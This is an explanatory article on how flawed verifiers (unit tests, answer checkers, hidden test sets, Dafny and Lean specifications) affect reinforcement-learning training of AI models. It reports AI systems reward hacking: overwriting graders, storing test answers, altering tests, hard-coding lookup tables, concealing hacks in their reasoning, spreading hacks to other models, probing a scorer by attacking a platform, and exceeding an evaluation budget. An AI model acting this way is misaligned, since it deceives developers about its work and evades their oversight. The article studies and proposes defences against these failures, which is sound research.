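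Passing a few tests is weak evidence that a program is correct. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) reports that MBPP, a collection of short Python problems, has about three tests per problem, and that an extended version, MBPP+, has about 105. Suppose the tests are drawn at random from the inputs a program will receive in use. A program that fails on 10% of those inputs would pass three tests 73% of the time, but would pass 105 tests only about once in 64,000 tries. If it fails on just 1% of inputs, it would pass three tests 97% of the time and 105 tests 35% of the time.

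Real tests aren't chosen at random, though. A good programmer picks cases that a faulty program is likely to fail, so one well-chosen test can be as informative as hundreds of random ones. But a program selected or trained to pass those particular tests will pass them more often than the calculation implies.

### Answer checkers and unit tests err in opposite directions

Mathematics problems usually have one correct answer, so a wrong answer rarely matches the key. But the same answer can take many forms, and a rule-based checker may not recognise all of them. Cai and colleagues give the example of seven islands, each with a one-in-five chance of holding treasure. The probability that exactly four do is 448/15625. A model answered 0.028672, which is the same number, but the checker rejected it because it wasn't written as a fraction.

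*From Accuracy to Robustness* measured how often three widely used checkers reject right answers. When they checked a strong reasoning model's answers, more than 99% of those they accepted were right (precision), but they accepted only 86% of the right answers on average (recall). Recall fell as the models got stronger, because stronger models solve problems whose answers are harder to match by rule. Gupta and Joshi put average recall at 86% to 93% on mathematics and only 35% to 58% on general science questions.

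Many of these errors come from how developers configure the checker. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which four configurations of common checkers accepted from 53.8% to 95.2% of the same rewritten correct answers. In one configuration, spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the failures. According to *TinyV* (2025), other common causes are differences in notation and answers that mix words and symbols. Rule checkers also occasionally accept wrong answers, and one in the audit accepted answers that were off by one whenever the correct answer was 10,000 or more.

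Wrongly rejecting correct answers during training modestly reduces a model's accuracy. *From Accuracy to Robustness* used a language model to re-examine the answers that the rules rejected, and the trained model's average accuracy rose from 55.0% to 57.3%. Longer training with the rules alone did not close the gap.

Unit tests, which each run a small piece of a program, tend to make the opposite error of accepting wrong programs. A correct function returns the right value whatever style it is written in, so a test that checks only the return value seldom rejects it. But a wrong program passes whenever the tests don't cover the cases it gets wrong. According to Gupta and Joshi, an 80-fold expansion of the tests in HumanEval, another set of short Python problems, lowered models' measured success by as much as 28.9%. Before any training, 15.3% of the programs that passed the original MBPP tests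 failed the extended ones.

Optimisation makes gaps in test coverage more dangerous. Ye and colleagues cite a program whose apparent sixfold speed-up came from regenerating the test values on request instead of storing them. They also cite an audit that found correctness failures in 39.5% of the GPU programs accepted by one optimisation system.

Gupta and Joshi report that an automated attacker that could keep revising its attempts found a wrong patch that passed the tests on 28.5% of the tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software repairs. With only one attempt, it found such a patch on 18.4%. The 28.5% figure is closer to what strong optimisation pressure could produce than the MBPP figure, which describes the mistakes a model happens to make.

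Stronger tests can introduce the opposite error, rejecting correct code. When language models wrote new tests to repair the weak ones, 61.9% of the new tests were defective and rejected even the project's own fix. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the direction of a verifier's errors depends more on what it checks and who built it than on whether it is an answer checker or a test suite.

### Tests that reject correct solutions

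Tests in benchmarks built from real software projects often have this fault, because the original programmers wrote them to check one particular fix. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently. The auditors found material flaws in the tests or the problem description for 59.4% of these tasks, even though developers had already screened them.

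That percentage does not apply to the whole benchmark, because a strong model is more likely to fail a broken task than a sound one. It amounts to about 82 tasks, so about 16% of the benchmark would be flawed even if every task outside the audit were sound. OpenAI also found increasing contamination and recommended the newer SWE-bench Pro instead.

SWE-bench Pro had similar problems. OpenAI's later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes tasks that were too strict, too vague or misleading, and notes that OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped it after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, the records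 of past changes.

Training sets made in the same way have the same faults. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team build tasks from past repairs on GitHub, keeping a test suite only if it fails on the original faulty code and passes with the project's own fix. This shows that the tests can detect that fix, but not that they match the instructions an agent receives. Some tests in their data checked behaviour unrelated to the task, and others required output that reproduced a typo.

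The team built a reviewing agent to find such mismatches. Its best version approved 87% of the tasks whose tests human reviewers thought matched the instructions. Of all the tasks it approved, the reviewers also approved 76%. Poor tasks were much more common among those the team's model never solved, so a zero success rate may be due to a flawed test. Training on the filtered tasks gave better results on two benchmarks and similar results on SWE-bench Verified.

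Under GRPO, a test that rejects every answer mostly wastes computing time. A test that requires a detail missing from the instructions is likely to do more harm, because an agent that remembers the original fix or looks it up can pass while an equally skilled agent working from the instructions fails. Training then reinforces remembering or looking up the fix.

### Faulty programs that did not spread

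Zhang examined what happens when a model trains on tests with natural gaps instead of planted ones. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on 250 MBPP problems for 400 steps. Five runs used the original tests as the reward, and five otherwise identical runs used the extra tests from MBPP+. Zhang fixed the main analysis in advance. A program counted as a false positive if it passed the original tests but failed the extra ones.

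Zhang found that training reward was 8.37 points higher with the original tests than with the extra tests. On 292 new problems, however, the models trained on the extra tests scored only 0.20 points higher (90% confidence interval −0.42 to 0.74). The original tests were leaky and greatly inflated the measured progress, but they did not cause a detectable loss of ability.

The inflation of 8.37 points is partly an artefact of the stricter tests. Zhang checked all 2,821 false positives that earned a reward in these runs and found that 47.6% were wrong programs. Most of the others failed for reasons such as faulty extra tests, inputs that the problem didn't allow, or time limits. The difference on new problems was small, but training added only about two points under either reward, so a loss of 0.75 points, the upper limit Zhang calculated, would be about a third of the gain.

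The false positives were easy to locate before training. Zhang sampled 16 programs per problem from the untrained model and ran both sets of tests on them. On the problems where the two sets gave different results, 45.9% of the programs rewarded during training were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the other problems. Repairing the tests for 18 problems would have removed about half of the false positives.

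These errors stayed at about 15% of rewarded programs during training, and the untrained model already made the same mistakes. This is a little surprising, because in about 12% of the groups with at least one accepted program, every accepted program was a false positive, so those groups pushed the model only towards programs that failed the extra tests. Zhang also found no increase with two other small models, even after 800 steps, although there were too few runs with one of them to rule out a modest increase.

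### A shortcut that works on every puzzle

The model in Zhang's experiment had no single trick that would pass every test. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff and colleagues gave models puzzles where such a trick existed. Each puzzle describes some trains, including which go east and which go west, and the model must find a rule that explains the difference. In the simplest case, train0 has a red car and goes east, while train1 has a blue car and goes west. A good answer is that a train goes east if it has a red car.

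The original checker applies the model's rule to the trains in the puzzle and tests whether it gives the correct directions. A model can pass by writing that train0 goes east and train1 goes west, which only repeats the question. Some models disguised this list as a rule, for example by writing that a train goes east if it contains one of several cars identified by name.

To fix this, the researchers also check the same answer against a copy of the puzzle in which train0 is renamed t1 and its car c1, while colours and other properties stay the same. The rule about red cars still gives the right directions, but the list fails because the copy contains no train0. The researchers count an answer as a shortcut if it passes the original check but fails the renamed one.

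Helff and colleagues then trained two copies of Olmo-3-7B for about 500 steps, using a different checker to reward each one. With the original checker, the scores from the two checks rose together until about step 250. The training reward then kept climbing while the score on renamed puzzles levelled off, and by the end the gap was about 3.5 points out of 10. When the check on renamed puzzles supplied the reward, the gap stayed near zero.

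Renaming catches only shortcuts that depend on names. If a model described each eastbound train by its full set of colours and lengths and joined these descriptions with "or", the answer would pass both checks and still explain nothing. The stricter checker removed the shortcut that the model had found, but it could still have other false positives that a model could exploit.

### Why did only one of the errors spread?

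| | Original MBPP tests | Original train-puzzle checker |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | Olmo-3-7B |
| What the verifier wrongly accepts | Different faulty programs for each problem | The same listing trick on every puzzle |
| Change during training | False positives stay at about 15% of rewarded programs | A gap opens near step 250 and keeps growing |
| Effect on real performance | No detectable loss | Progress stalls |

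Gupta and Joshi explain results like these by whether the model can exploit the error. A faulty program that passes the tests for one MBPP problem is of little use on the next, so rewarding it teaches the model almost nothing it can reuse. When correct and faulty programs both pass, they earn the same reward, so GRPO does not favour the faulty ones. But the listing trick works on every puzzle, so each reward for it makes the model more likely to use it on all the others.

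The shortcut also helps a model most on the puzzles it is least able to solve genuinely. On the hardest puzzles, GPT-5 nano found a genuine rule 3% of the time and used a shortcut 74% of the time. GPT-5 mini used more shortcuts when given more computation, with none across 1,000 puzzles at its low reasoning setting, 32 at medium and more than 80 at high.

This explanation fits the planted-error experiments, in which models exploited a trigger that always worked and ignored one that worked half the time. But the two studies used different models and tasks, and neither isolated the effect of how widely a trick could be used. Model size alone is a poor predictor of shortcut use, since the full GPT-5 used just four shortcuts in the 1,000 puzzles. Training length may matter more, since Helff and colleagues found no shortcuts in OLMo-3 32B but 13 in OLMo-3.1 32B, which had more reinforcement learning.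 Zhang's flat results over 400 to 800 steps are therefore weak evidence about much longer runs.

### Graders that an agent can reach

Altering the grader is another trick that works on every task. In an experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, models could overwrite the program that evaluated them. By the end, one small model, Phi-4-mini, hacked the evaluator 99.9% of the time and solved 1.2% of the problems at the first attempt. Thirteen released frontier models exploited the scripts that graded tool-using agents at rates ranging from 0% to 22.3%.

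Developers can look for such flaws before training begins. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes fuzzing the verifier, which means feeding it many deliberately flawed outputs to see which it accepts. One flaw to look for is accepting text printed by the program as proof that the program works. Running the tests in a separate environment that the agent can't write to prevents many of the remaining exploits.

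Isolation doesn't help if the agent gets the answer elsewhere. The Qwen Team had removed later changes from the project histories and cut off network access where tasks didn't need it. After that, attempts that interfered with the tests or the grader passed less often than average, but those that retrieved the original fix still passed more often. The team therefore added a monitor that checked each agent's full record, including its commands, network requests and edited files, against a list of known cheating patterns. If the record matched one, the training algorithm applied a penalty. After each stretch of training, a reviewing agent read a sample of new attempts and added any recurring trick to the list.

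*The Verification Horizon* gives the results as averages over three versions of SWE-bench. The row for all passes adds the two rows above it.

| Share of attempts | Without monitoring | With monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests, not flagged ("clean") | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Passed the tests, flagged ("hacked") | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| All passes | 68.79% | 61.09% |

The ordinary test score fell by almost eight points, so a developer who looked only at passes would have preferred the model that cheated more. The gain in clean solutions depends on the monitor, because any cheating it missed counts as clean. The same monitor supplied the training penalty, so training favoured cheating that it could not detect.

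Undetected hacks are still unlikely to explain the whole improvement. If the monitor missed nothing in the unmonitored run, about a third of the solutions counted as clean in the monitored run would have to be hacks for the true gain to be zero. The reviewing agent's regular searches make that many misses less likely, but only an independent check of the unflagged solutions could settle the question. The comparison also depends on when training stops, because the unmonitored model's clean score dropped sharply late in the run.

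### When hacking spreads beyond the task

A model that learns to cheat on tests may become broadly misaligned, behaving badly well outside the original task. Zhang cites a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, for this finding. It probably doesn't apply to every false positive. Zhang points out that an ordinary bug that happens to pass doesn't involve the cheating that seems to drive the effect, although the MBPP experiment did not test this.

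Hacking can also pass from one model to another without further training. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) first trained four open models on hard programming problems with an evaluator that submitted code could manipulate. The models had already studied documents about that evaluator. A stricter evaluator, used only for auditing, showed that all four learned to pass without solving the problems. In their written reasoning, two of the models almost always concealed the hack or presented it as legitimate.

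The researchers then gave 14 other models accepted programs from two of the trained models, as examples to consult while solving different problems. With ten examples from the more influential of the two, Claude Opus 4.7 reproduced the hack in 85% of its submissions, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 77%, and GPT-5.5 in less than 1%. Most of the open models seldom copied it. Programs from models trained only on the documents, or only with reinforcement learning, hardly spread hacking, so the setup was unusually favourable to its spread.

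If a team of agents saves accepted programs for later use, a single false positive can affect many later tasks. Hu and colleagues reduced the number of hacks in the final code by having either the programming agent or a separate agent review it, but the separate reviewers also rejected some genuine solutions. Correcting the reward afterwards may not fully undo what the model learned. In another experiment that Zhang cites, training with a correct reward reduced the rate of hacking to 3%, but the model kept the ability to hack.

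## What does keeping the tests hidden add?

Hiding a test suite stops an agent from copying the expected answers or fitting its program to individual cases. But if the hidden tests supply the reward, training can still optimise the model for the suite, because every verdict changes the model's weights. In the arithmetic experiments, models learned to exploit the word "python" without ever seeing the verifier's code.

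A test result is independent evidence only if no update has depended on it, including updates that people make. If developers see a poor final score and go back to an earlier checkpoint, they have used the tests to choose the model, so its score on them is no longer independent evidence.

| Tests | Can the system read them? | Do updates depend on them? | What they guard against |
|---|---|---|---|
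| Visible | Yes | Yes | Failure on those particular cases |
| Hidden, but used for rewards or selection | No | Yes | Also answers copied from the tests |
| Hidden and unused | No | No | Also optimisation for the tests |

### How well do withheld tests expose cheating?

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) compared withheld tests with other ways of catching agents that cheat. The benchmark, first released in November 2025, has 154 hard problems from programming contests. Each agent had ten minutes per problem and worked in a folder containing the problem, most of its tests and the script that ran them. It could edit all of these files. The researchers withheld a random 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten, without telling the agent.

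Nine of the problems were ambiguous, for instance because the tests accepted only one of several valid answers. The table shows how often three commercial coding agents cheated or took shortcuts. A heuristic solution is one that works on many inputs without solving the general problem.

| Behaviour | Codex (GPT-5) | Claude Code (Claude Sonnet 4) | Gemini CLI (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored answers or altered tests, 145 clear problems | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.7% |
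| Heuristic solution, 145 clear problems | 0.7% | 20.7% | 0% |
| Stored answers, 9 ambiguous problems | 44.4% | 33.3% | 22.2% |

The rates on ambiguous problems come from only two to four cases per agent, and some of those problems were almost impossible to pass honestly. The models tested are also from 2025. In a separate comparison of ten models, later Anthropic reasoning models cheated less, but there was no significant trend across all developers.

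Across the three agents, 14 submissions passed every visible test but failed at least one withheld test. Seven were hacks, three were heuristic solutions, and four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case. Gabor and colleagues count the honest attempts as false alarms, which is right if the aim is to detect cheating. But those programs didn't fully work, so it was right to reject them if the tests are used to decide what to reward.

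Three of Claude's heuristic solutions passed all the tests, including the withheld ones. One kind of heuristic solves small inputs correctly and returns a fixed answer, such as 0, for all large ones. If that answer is correct for most of the large inputs in the suite, a random sample of the suite is unlikely to include a test that the program fails.

A language model that read the code did better at detecting cheating. On the clear problems, GPT-5 raised one false alarm across the Codex and Claude submissions and had no known misses. A check for changes to the test files flagged only Gemini, which deleted or altered them in six runs, although its programs in those runs were correct. That check can't detect answers stored in the program.

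The judge's measured accuracy may be higher than its true accuracy, because people mainly reviewed submissions that at least one detector had flagged. Contest programs are short, and Gabor and colleagues note that judges have done worse on larger codebases. Using the judge as a reward would also subject it to the kind of optimisation that has made other learned judges unreliable.

### The gap on long tasks

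In *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), the visible tests check each feature separately, while the hidden tests combine features that must work together according to the instructions. For a database, one visible test might join two tables and another might group rows, while a hidden test does both in a single query. Randomly splitting one suite into visible and hidden tests would instead check the same kinds of behaviour in both sets. The 30 tasks in *SpecBench* range from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000 lines.

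Agents built on both strong and weak models passed nearly all the visible tests. Claude Code scored 43 to 48 points lower on the hidden tests than on the visible ones, depending on how the surrounding program searched for solutions. Large gaps were more common on larger tasks. The 90th percentile of the gap rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in code size, but the fit was loose (R² = 0.21), so size is a poor predictor of the gap on any one task.

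One run on a C compiler shows how choosing programs by their visible test scores can discard the better one. The agent wrote a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. It later wrote a 2,900-line table that recognised the visible test programs and returned their stored outputs. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The search kept the table because its visible score was higher.

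Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap between visible and hidden test scores reward hacking, but by their own classification deliberate exploits were rare. More often, features that worked individually failed when combined. One database, for example, passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. The hidden tests are also harder, so an unfinished program would score lower on them even if it contained no exploits. Whatever the cause, the visible score greatly overstated how well these programs worked, and a developer who relied on it would have adopted many bad ones.

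Making the visible tests more like the hidden ones had mixed results. Adding tests that combined features reduced the gap on the database task from 35 points to 9, but the gap on the C compiler grew by 25 points. Zhao and colleagues suggest that richer tests help when an agent is able to do the task and lacks only the signal.

More optimisation didn't reliably close the gap either. In an earlier study of 43 tasks in speeding up GPU programs, the same team compared how often agents improved the visible measure with how often they improved real training speed. The difference grew from 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps to 57.8 after 100.

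### How reuse spends a hidden set

Developers could avoid choosing the lookup table by selecting on hidden scores, but each selection makes those scores less trustworthy. The best of many candidates usually owes part of its score to luck. If the candidates are fixed before anyone sees a score, a standard result limits how large that part can be. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, state it as a probability, which rearranges to

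ε = √(ln(2k/δ) / (2n))

Here k is the number of candidates and n is the number of hidden tasks, drawn independently from the kind of work that matters. With probability at least 1 − δ, every candidate's hidden score is within ε of its true success rate. The table uses n = 500 and δ = 0.05.

| Candidates fixed in advance | Margin |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6.1 points |
| 100 | 9.1 points |
| 10,000 | 11.4 points |

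The margin grows slowly with the number of candidates, k, because it depends on the logarithm of k, so one hidden set can safely compare many candidates. But the margin is wide even for one candidate. Measuring 100 candidates to within 2 points takes about 10,400 tasks by this formula.

The formula is valid only if the hidden tasks are a fresh random sample for each candidate. It no longer holds when earlier scores influence later candidates, because those candidates already contain information about the sample.

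Suppose a hidden test consists of 500 yes-or-no questions, and someone who knows none of the answers submits 100 random answer sheets and sees only the total score for each. They flip every answer on the sheets that scored below half, then submit the majority answer to each question across all 100 sheets. That final sheet would score about 64% on average, although its true accuracy on new questions is 50%. The 14-point error is well outside the 9-point margin for 100 candidates fixed in advance.

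The general problem is how many candidates a process could have reached. A series of 100 replies of "better" or "worse" has 2¹⁰⁰ possible sequences, and each could have led to a different next candidate. A bound that covers all of them has a margin of about 27 points on 500 tasks. The margin now grows with the square root of the number of replies instead of the square root of its logarithm.

These are worst cases, and ordinary use can cause much less overfitting. Blum and Hardt found little overfitting to the public leaderboard when they examined real submissions to a contest on Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions. But an automated search that tries thousands of changes and keeps whatever scores best is probably closer to the worst case than a person who submits a few models is.

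### Revealing less with each score

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, reports a new score only if it beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. It also rounds reported scores, which hides small differences. If the margin is 5 points, the reported score can change only about 20 times, however many candidates someone submits. This greatly reduces the number of different sequences of submissions that feedback can lead to.

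In a simulated attack, the Ladder's scores stayed close to the truth while those of a Kaggle-style leaderboard quickly became inaccurate. But for 500 tasks and 100 submissions, the mathematical guarantee is only that the reported score is within about 42 points of the truth, even with the best choice of margin. The Ladder's theoretical advantage appears with much larger test sets and many more submissions.

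The Ladder also assumes that each participant has one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of test cases sufficient for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds. Ten agents that receive separate feedback and share what they learn would probably pose the same problem as ten accounts.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, propose a reusable holdout called Thresholdout. For each candidate, it compares the score on visible data with the score on hidden data:

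1. If the two scores are close, it returns the visible score, which reveals only that they are close.
2. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the hidden score with a little random noise and deducts one from a budget.
3. Once the budget runs out, it stops answering.

The threshold is also slightly random, so nobody can work out the hidden score by probing the threshold. With suitable noise, the number of questions that can be answered accurately may grow exponentially with the size of the hidden set, provided that few answers count against the budget.

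Dwork and colleagues tested this on data with nothing to learn. They generated 20,000 examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label, and hid half of the examples. An analyst kept attributes that seemed to predict the label in both halves and combined them into a classifier. About 500 attributes would meet this criterion by chance. The classifier's true accuracy was 50%, but its accuracy was more than 63% when measured on the hidden half in the ordinary way. When the analyst could consult the hidden half only through Thresholdout, the reported accuracy was correct to within about 4 points. In a second experiment, where 20 attributes did carry some information, the analyst still found a good classifier using Thresholdout.

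Thresholdout would be less useful for the long coding tasks in *SpecBench*. It saves its budget only when visible and hidden scores mostly agree, and on these tasks they often differed by tens of points. Nearly every query would use up some of the budget, and developers would soon be unable to query the hidden set. Dwork and colleagues offer a way to reuse a hidden set when overfitting is occasional, but developers who expect a persistent gap between the scores still need fresh tests.

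### What secrecy cannot fix

All of these guarantees account only for chance in which tests were drawn. They don't apply to behaviour that the tests never cover, and hidden tests written by the same people as the visible ones tend to miss the same cases. Keeping a test hidden also doesn't correct a wrong expected answer.

Zhao and colleagues examined a 186,000-line C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under human supervision. It passes the whole GCC torture suite, more than 900 programs widely used to check compilers. On *SpecBench* it passed 97.8% of the visible tests but 83.3% of the hidden ones, mainly because it accepted invalid programs. For example, it compiled a program with a "break" statement outside any loop, which a C compiler should reject.

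The torture suite checks only that valid programs produce the right output, so withholding half of it during development would not have revealed the fault. Even the score of 83.3% is inflated, because 150 of the 299 hidden tests came from the torture suite, which the compiler's developers had used throughout.

Hidden tests also give a capable agent a reason to find out how it is graded. OpenAI agents attacked the model-hosting platform Hugging Face during an evaluation, and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked.

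### Enforcing separation and query budgets

Developers can enforce the separation in software instead of relying on an agent to respect it. *VeRO* (Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness for a coding agent that improves another agent by editing its prompts, tools and code. Access rules block the coding agent from the test data and the evaluation code. The coding agent can evaluate a new version only through a tool that refuses requests beyond a fixed limit, which was eight in the main experiments. The harness also saves every version so that people can inspect, restore or re-evaluate it.

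To see whether written rules would be enough, Ursekar and colleagues gave Claude Code a similar task without these controls. The prompt told it not to look at test answers and to run no more than eight evaluations on the training questions. A second model reviewed the record and flagged ten messages. Four concerned test questions that the agent had displayed with their answers, once while checking the dataset's structure. The other six all concerned one overrun, in which the agent evaluated ten versions, counted one as a duplicate, and treated the remaining nine as within the limit.

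This was a single run, and the reviewer found no sign that the agent had written test answers into the program. Still, the run shows that a capable agent may break clear rules even when it gains little from it. A developer who trusted the rules would have thought the test set was untouched.

In the harness's main experiments, most tasks had separate data for developing versions, for choosing the best one, and for a final test that played no part in the choice. In one run on mathematics problems, the score used to choose the best version rose from 78% to 92%, but the final test showed no comparable gain. Luck could account for the whole 14-point rise, because the selection set had only 60 problems, and the formula above gives a margin of about 18 points for a single candidate on a set that size.

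Ursekar and colleagues had no unused set for GAIA, a collection of questions for AI assistants. They used the same 87 questions to choose the best version and to report its score. The average score in the most successful configuration rose from 7% to 26%, but some of that gain may come from choosing a version that happened to do well on those questions.

A small query budget can end a search that is still making progress. On a simulated customer-service task, the final test score was 41.2% with a budget of two evaluations and 52.8% with a budget of 32. On the mathematics and science questions, larger budgets made almost no difference. The right budget therefore depends on the task as well as the size of the hidden set.

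Hidden data can also limit changes to the verifier. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues describe early results from a system that improves both agents and the learned judges that score them. It replaces a judge only if a challenger does better on a fixed hidden set of examples with known answers. The comparison uses a cautious lower estimate of each judge's accuracy, so a challenger is less likely to win by luck. Replacements can happen only at checkpoints, and the gap between checkpoints doubles each time, so a search of 1,000 evaluations has about ten checkpoints.

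The team chose this spacing to save computation, and it also limits how often the hidden set can change the judge. But the set never changes, and its earlier results have shaped the search that produces later challengers. To check that the judges are still improving, developers would need a separate set of examples that the search has never used.

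## What does a formal proof guarantee?

A formal proof about a program covers every possible input, so it can rule out faults that no hidden test triggers. But it rules out only faults that violate the specification.

### How proof checkers work

Lean is a language for writing programs and mathematical proofs. A theorem in Lean is a formal statement, and a proof is a chain of steps, each of which must follow one of a small set of logical rules. A small program called the kernel checks that the steps establish exactly that statement. The check is the same whether a person or a language model found the proof, and regardless of how many failed attempts came first.

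Dafny, a programming language, automates more of the work. Programmers attach a precondition, which limits the inputs, and a postcondition, which describes the output. Dafny turns the code and these conditions into logical questions for an automatic solver. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SpecRL*, give the example of a function that finds the largest number in a list by remembering the largest one so far. The programmer also supplies an invariant, a claim that should stay true throughout the loop. Here it is that the remembered number is at least as large as every number already examined. The solver has to confirm three things:

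1. The invariant is true before the loop starts.
2. If it is true before one pass through the loop, it is still true afterwards.
3. When the loop ends, the invariant implies the postcondition.

For each step, the solver looks for a case in which the assumptions hold and the conclusion fails. If it shows that no such case exists, the step is proved. If it stops without an answer, Dafny rejects the program, even though the program may be correct. *Re:Form* (Yan, Che and colleagues, 2025) describes Dafny's verdicts as sound but not complete, meaning that Dafny never accepts an invalid claim but sometimes fails to confirm a valid one.

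### A sorting function that returns nothing

Suppose the specification for a sorting function requires only that no number in the output be larger than the one after it. A function that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, because an empty list has no numbers in the wrong order. Dafny would verify that function for every input. The table shows what happens to the input [3, 1, 2] as the specification gets stricter.

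| What the specification requires | A wrong output that it still allows |
|---|---|
| The output is in order | [] |
| Also, it has the same length as the input | [0, 0, 0] |
| Also, every number in it occurs in the input | [1, 1, 1] |
| Also, each number occurs as often as in the input | None |

A single test that expects [1, 2, 3] would catch all three wrong outputs, so a proof that a program meets a weak specification can be worse evidence of correctness than one well-chosen test.

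### Training against weak specifications

In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, a master's thesis at MIT, Tan (2026) used such specifications to supply the reward for training a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model to write Dafny programs with a variant of GRPO. A program earned full reward if Dafny verified it and partial reward if it only compiled. The average reward on held-out tasks rose from 2.2% of the maximum to a peak of 58.1%, then fell to 53.9%. Because of the partial credit, these figures overstate the share of programs that Dafny verified.

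Tan then read the model's answers to five of the held-out tasks and found that it often earned rewards without solving the intended problem. In one task, the postcondition required only a non-negative result, so the model returned 0. In another, the specification included a helper function that calculated the remaining area of a farm, and the model called it. That program gives the right answer if the helper is right, but rewarding it teaches the model to copy a solution instead of working one out. The partial credit also favoured stock programs that compiled but proved nothing. Five tasks are too few to show how much of the rise came from weak specifications.

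To remove such tasks, Tan had a language model rate 2,334 tasks for difficulty, leaked solutions and how well the specification matched the problem, which left 1,149. When Tan repeated the training on these, held-out reward peaked at 24.7% and ended at 9.7%.

In a further experiment, a 30-billion-parameter model could make up to four attempts at each task and see Dafny's error messages between attempts. The share of held-out tasks it verified within four attempts rose from 5.4% to 31.1%. The model, the reward and the number of attempts all changed, so the difference between 9.7% and 31.1% doesn't measure the benefit of the error messages. The messages may have contributed little, since about 95% of the successes in the training logs came on the first attempt.

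Filtering made the reward more meaningful but also rarer. If a model solves a task 1% of the time, a group of eight answers contains a success only about 8% of the time. In the other groups, the verifier rejects every answer, which leaves GRPO with almost no training signal. A developer who sees faster progress on unfiltered tasks may therefore be tempted to keep the weak specifications.

A model can also create the weakness itself if it writes the specification. Yan and colleagues trained models to add specifications to existing code and rewarded them when Dafny verified the result. The verification rate rose, but the specifications got weaker because the models left out anything that was hard to prove. An extra reward stopped the decline but slightly lowered the verification rate. To earn it, a specification had to cover every input that a reference specification covered and guarantee at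 least as much about the output. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written the references, so a model could still earn the reward if it left out something that Claude had also left out.

### Theorems that don't match the problem

Translating a mathematical problem from ordinary language into Lean can introduce the same weakness, because the translator may omit a condition or overlook one of Lean's conventions. For natural numbers, for example, Lean evaluates both 2 − 3 and division by zero as 0.

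*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) audited 13 versions of five Lean benchmarks, containing about 10,000 problems. Its automatic checks raised 4,833 warnings. In 398 cases, the checks also produced machine-checkable evidence that a statement was unprovable or empty. The versions overlap and many warnings may be harmless, so these numbers are not error rates.

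Flaws in formal statements can make a prover look better or worse than it is. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 flawed statements that two models had failed to prove. One model then proved three of them and the other proved two. In another benchmark, the original statements were too weak, and correcting them lowered the models' scores.

Careful human review can miss mistakes in formalised theorem statements. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) describes 50 theorems that people translated and reviewed by hand. Later audits by AI models found translation mistakes in 11 of them. In seven others, the original paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the theorem was false.

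### How can developers detect a weak specification?

A proof guarantees nothing if the specification's assumptions contradict each other, because anything can be proved from a contradiction. *DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) tests for this by asking Dafny to prove a claim that is plainly false. A successful proof shows that the assumptions are contradictory, but a failed attempt doesn't show that they are consistent, because the solver can miss a proof.

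*Beyond LLM Judge* (Mei and Douglas, 2026) uses a similar vacuity check in Lean, which replaces the theorem's conclusion with a meaningless one and tests whether the proof still works. Mei and Douglas introduced the check after finding contradictory assumptions in a statement that a language model had judged faithful to its source. Their method combines it with review by language models and a numerical check of the formula at sample points. Across three datasets, 1.9% to 9.2% of the statements the method accepted were wrong, compared with 4.4% to 15.7% when GPT-5.5 was the sole judge. The method also flagged 15% to 45% of the correct statements, compared with 8% to 18% for GPT-5.5. That may be acceptable for a trusted library, but filtering a training set this way would discard much of it.

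Mutation can catch a specification that is consistent but too permissive, like the sorting one, which a vacuity check would miss. Silva and colleagues make small changes to a verified program and look for a changed version that Dafny still verifies but that gives a different output on some input. Finding one proves the specification allows more than one answer. For example, one function counted the extra rungs a ladder needed, but its specification required only that the count not be negative. For a ladder whose first rung was at height 463, with steps of at most 1, the original program returned 462, but a changed version that always returned 0 also passed verification.

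They applied this test to 3,910 verified Dafny functions, along with a second test that tries to prove that only one output is possible. By their definition, 85% of the specifications were weak. In one group of files, 70.2% of the specifications that the benchmark had labelled strong were weak. Weakness isn't always a fault, since a request for any route between two cities has many good answers. A strong specification can also be wrong. For example, a specification would count as strong if it required the faulty median function's output of 3 for [1, 2, 3, 4] and fixed one output for every other list.

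Huang and colleagues use a similar idea as a reward for models that write specifications. They run the existing program, change its outputs to wrong ones, and measure how many the specification rejects. For the function that finds the largest number, the input [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] should give 5. A specification that only requires the result to be at least as large as every number would reject 3 but allow 14 and 100. Only specifications that Dafny has verified can earn this part of the reward, so a model can't score well by writing a specification that rejects everything.

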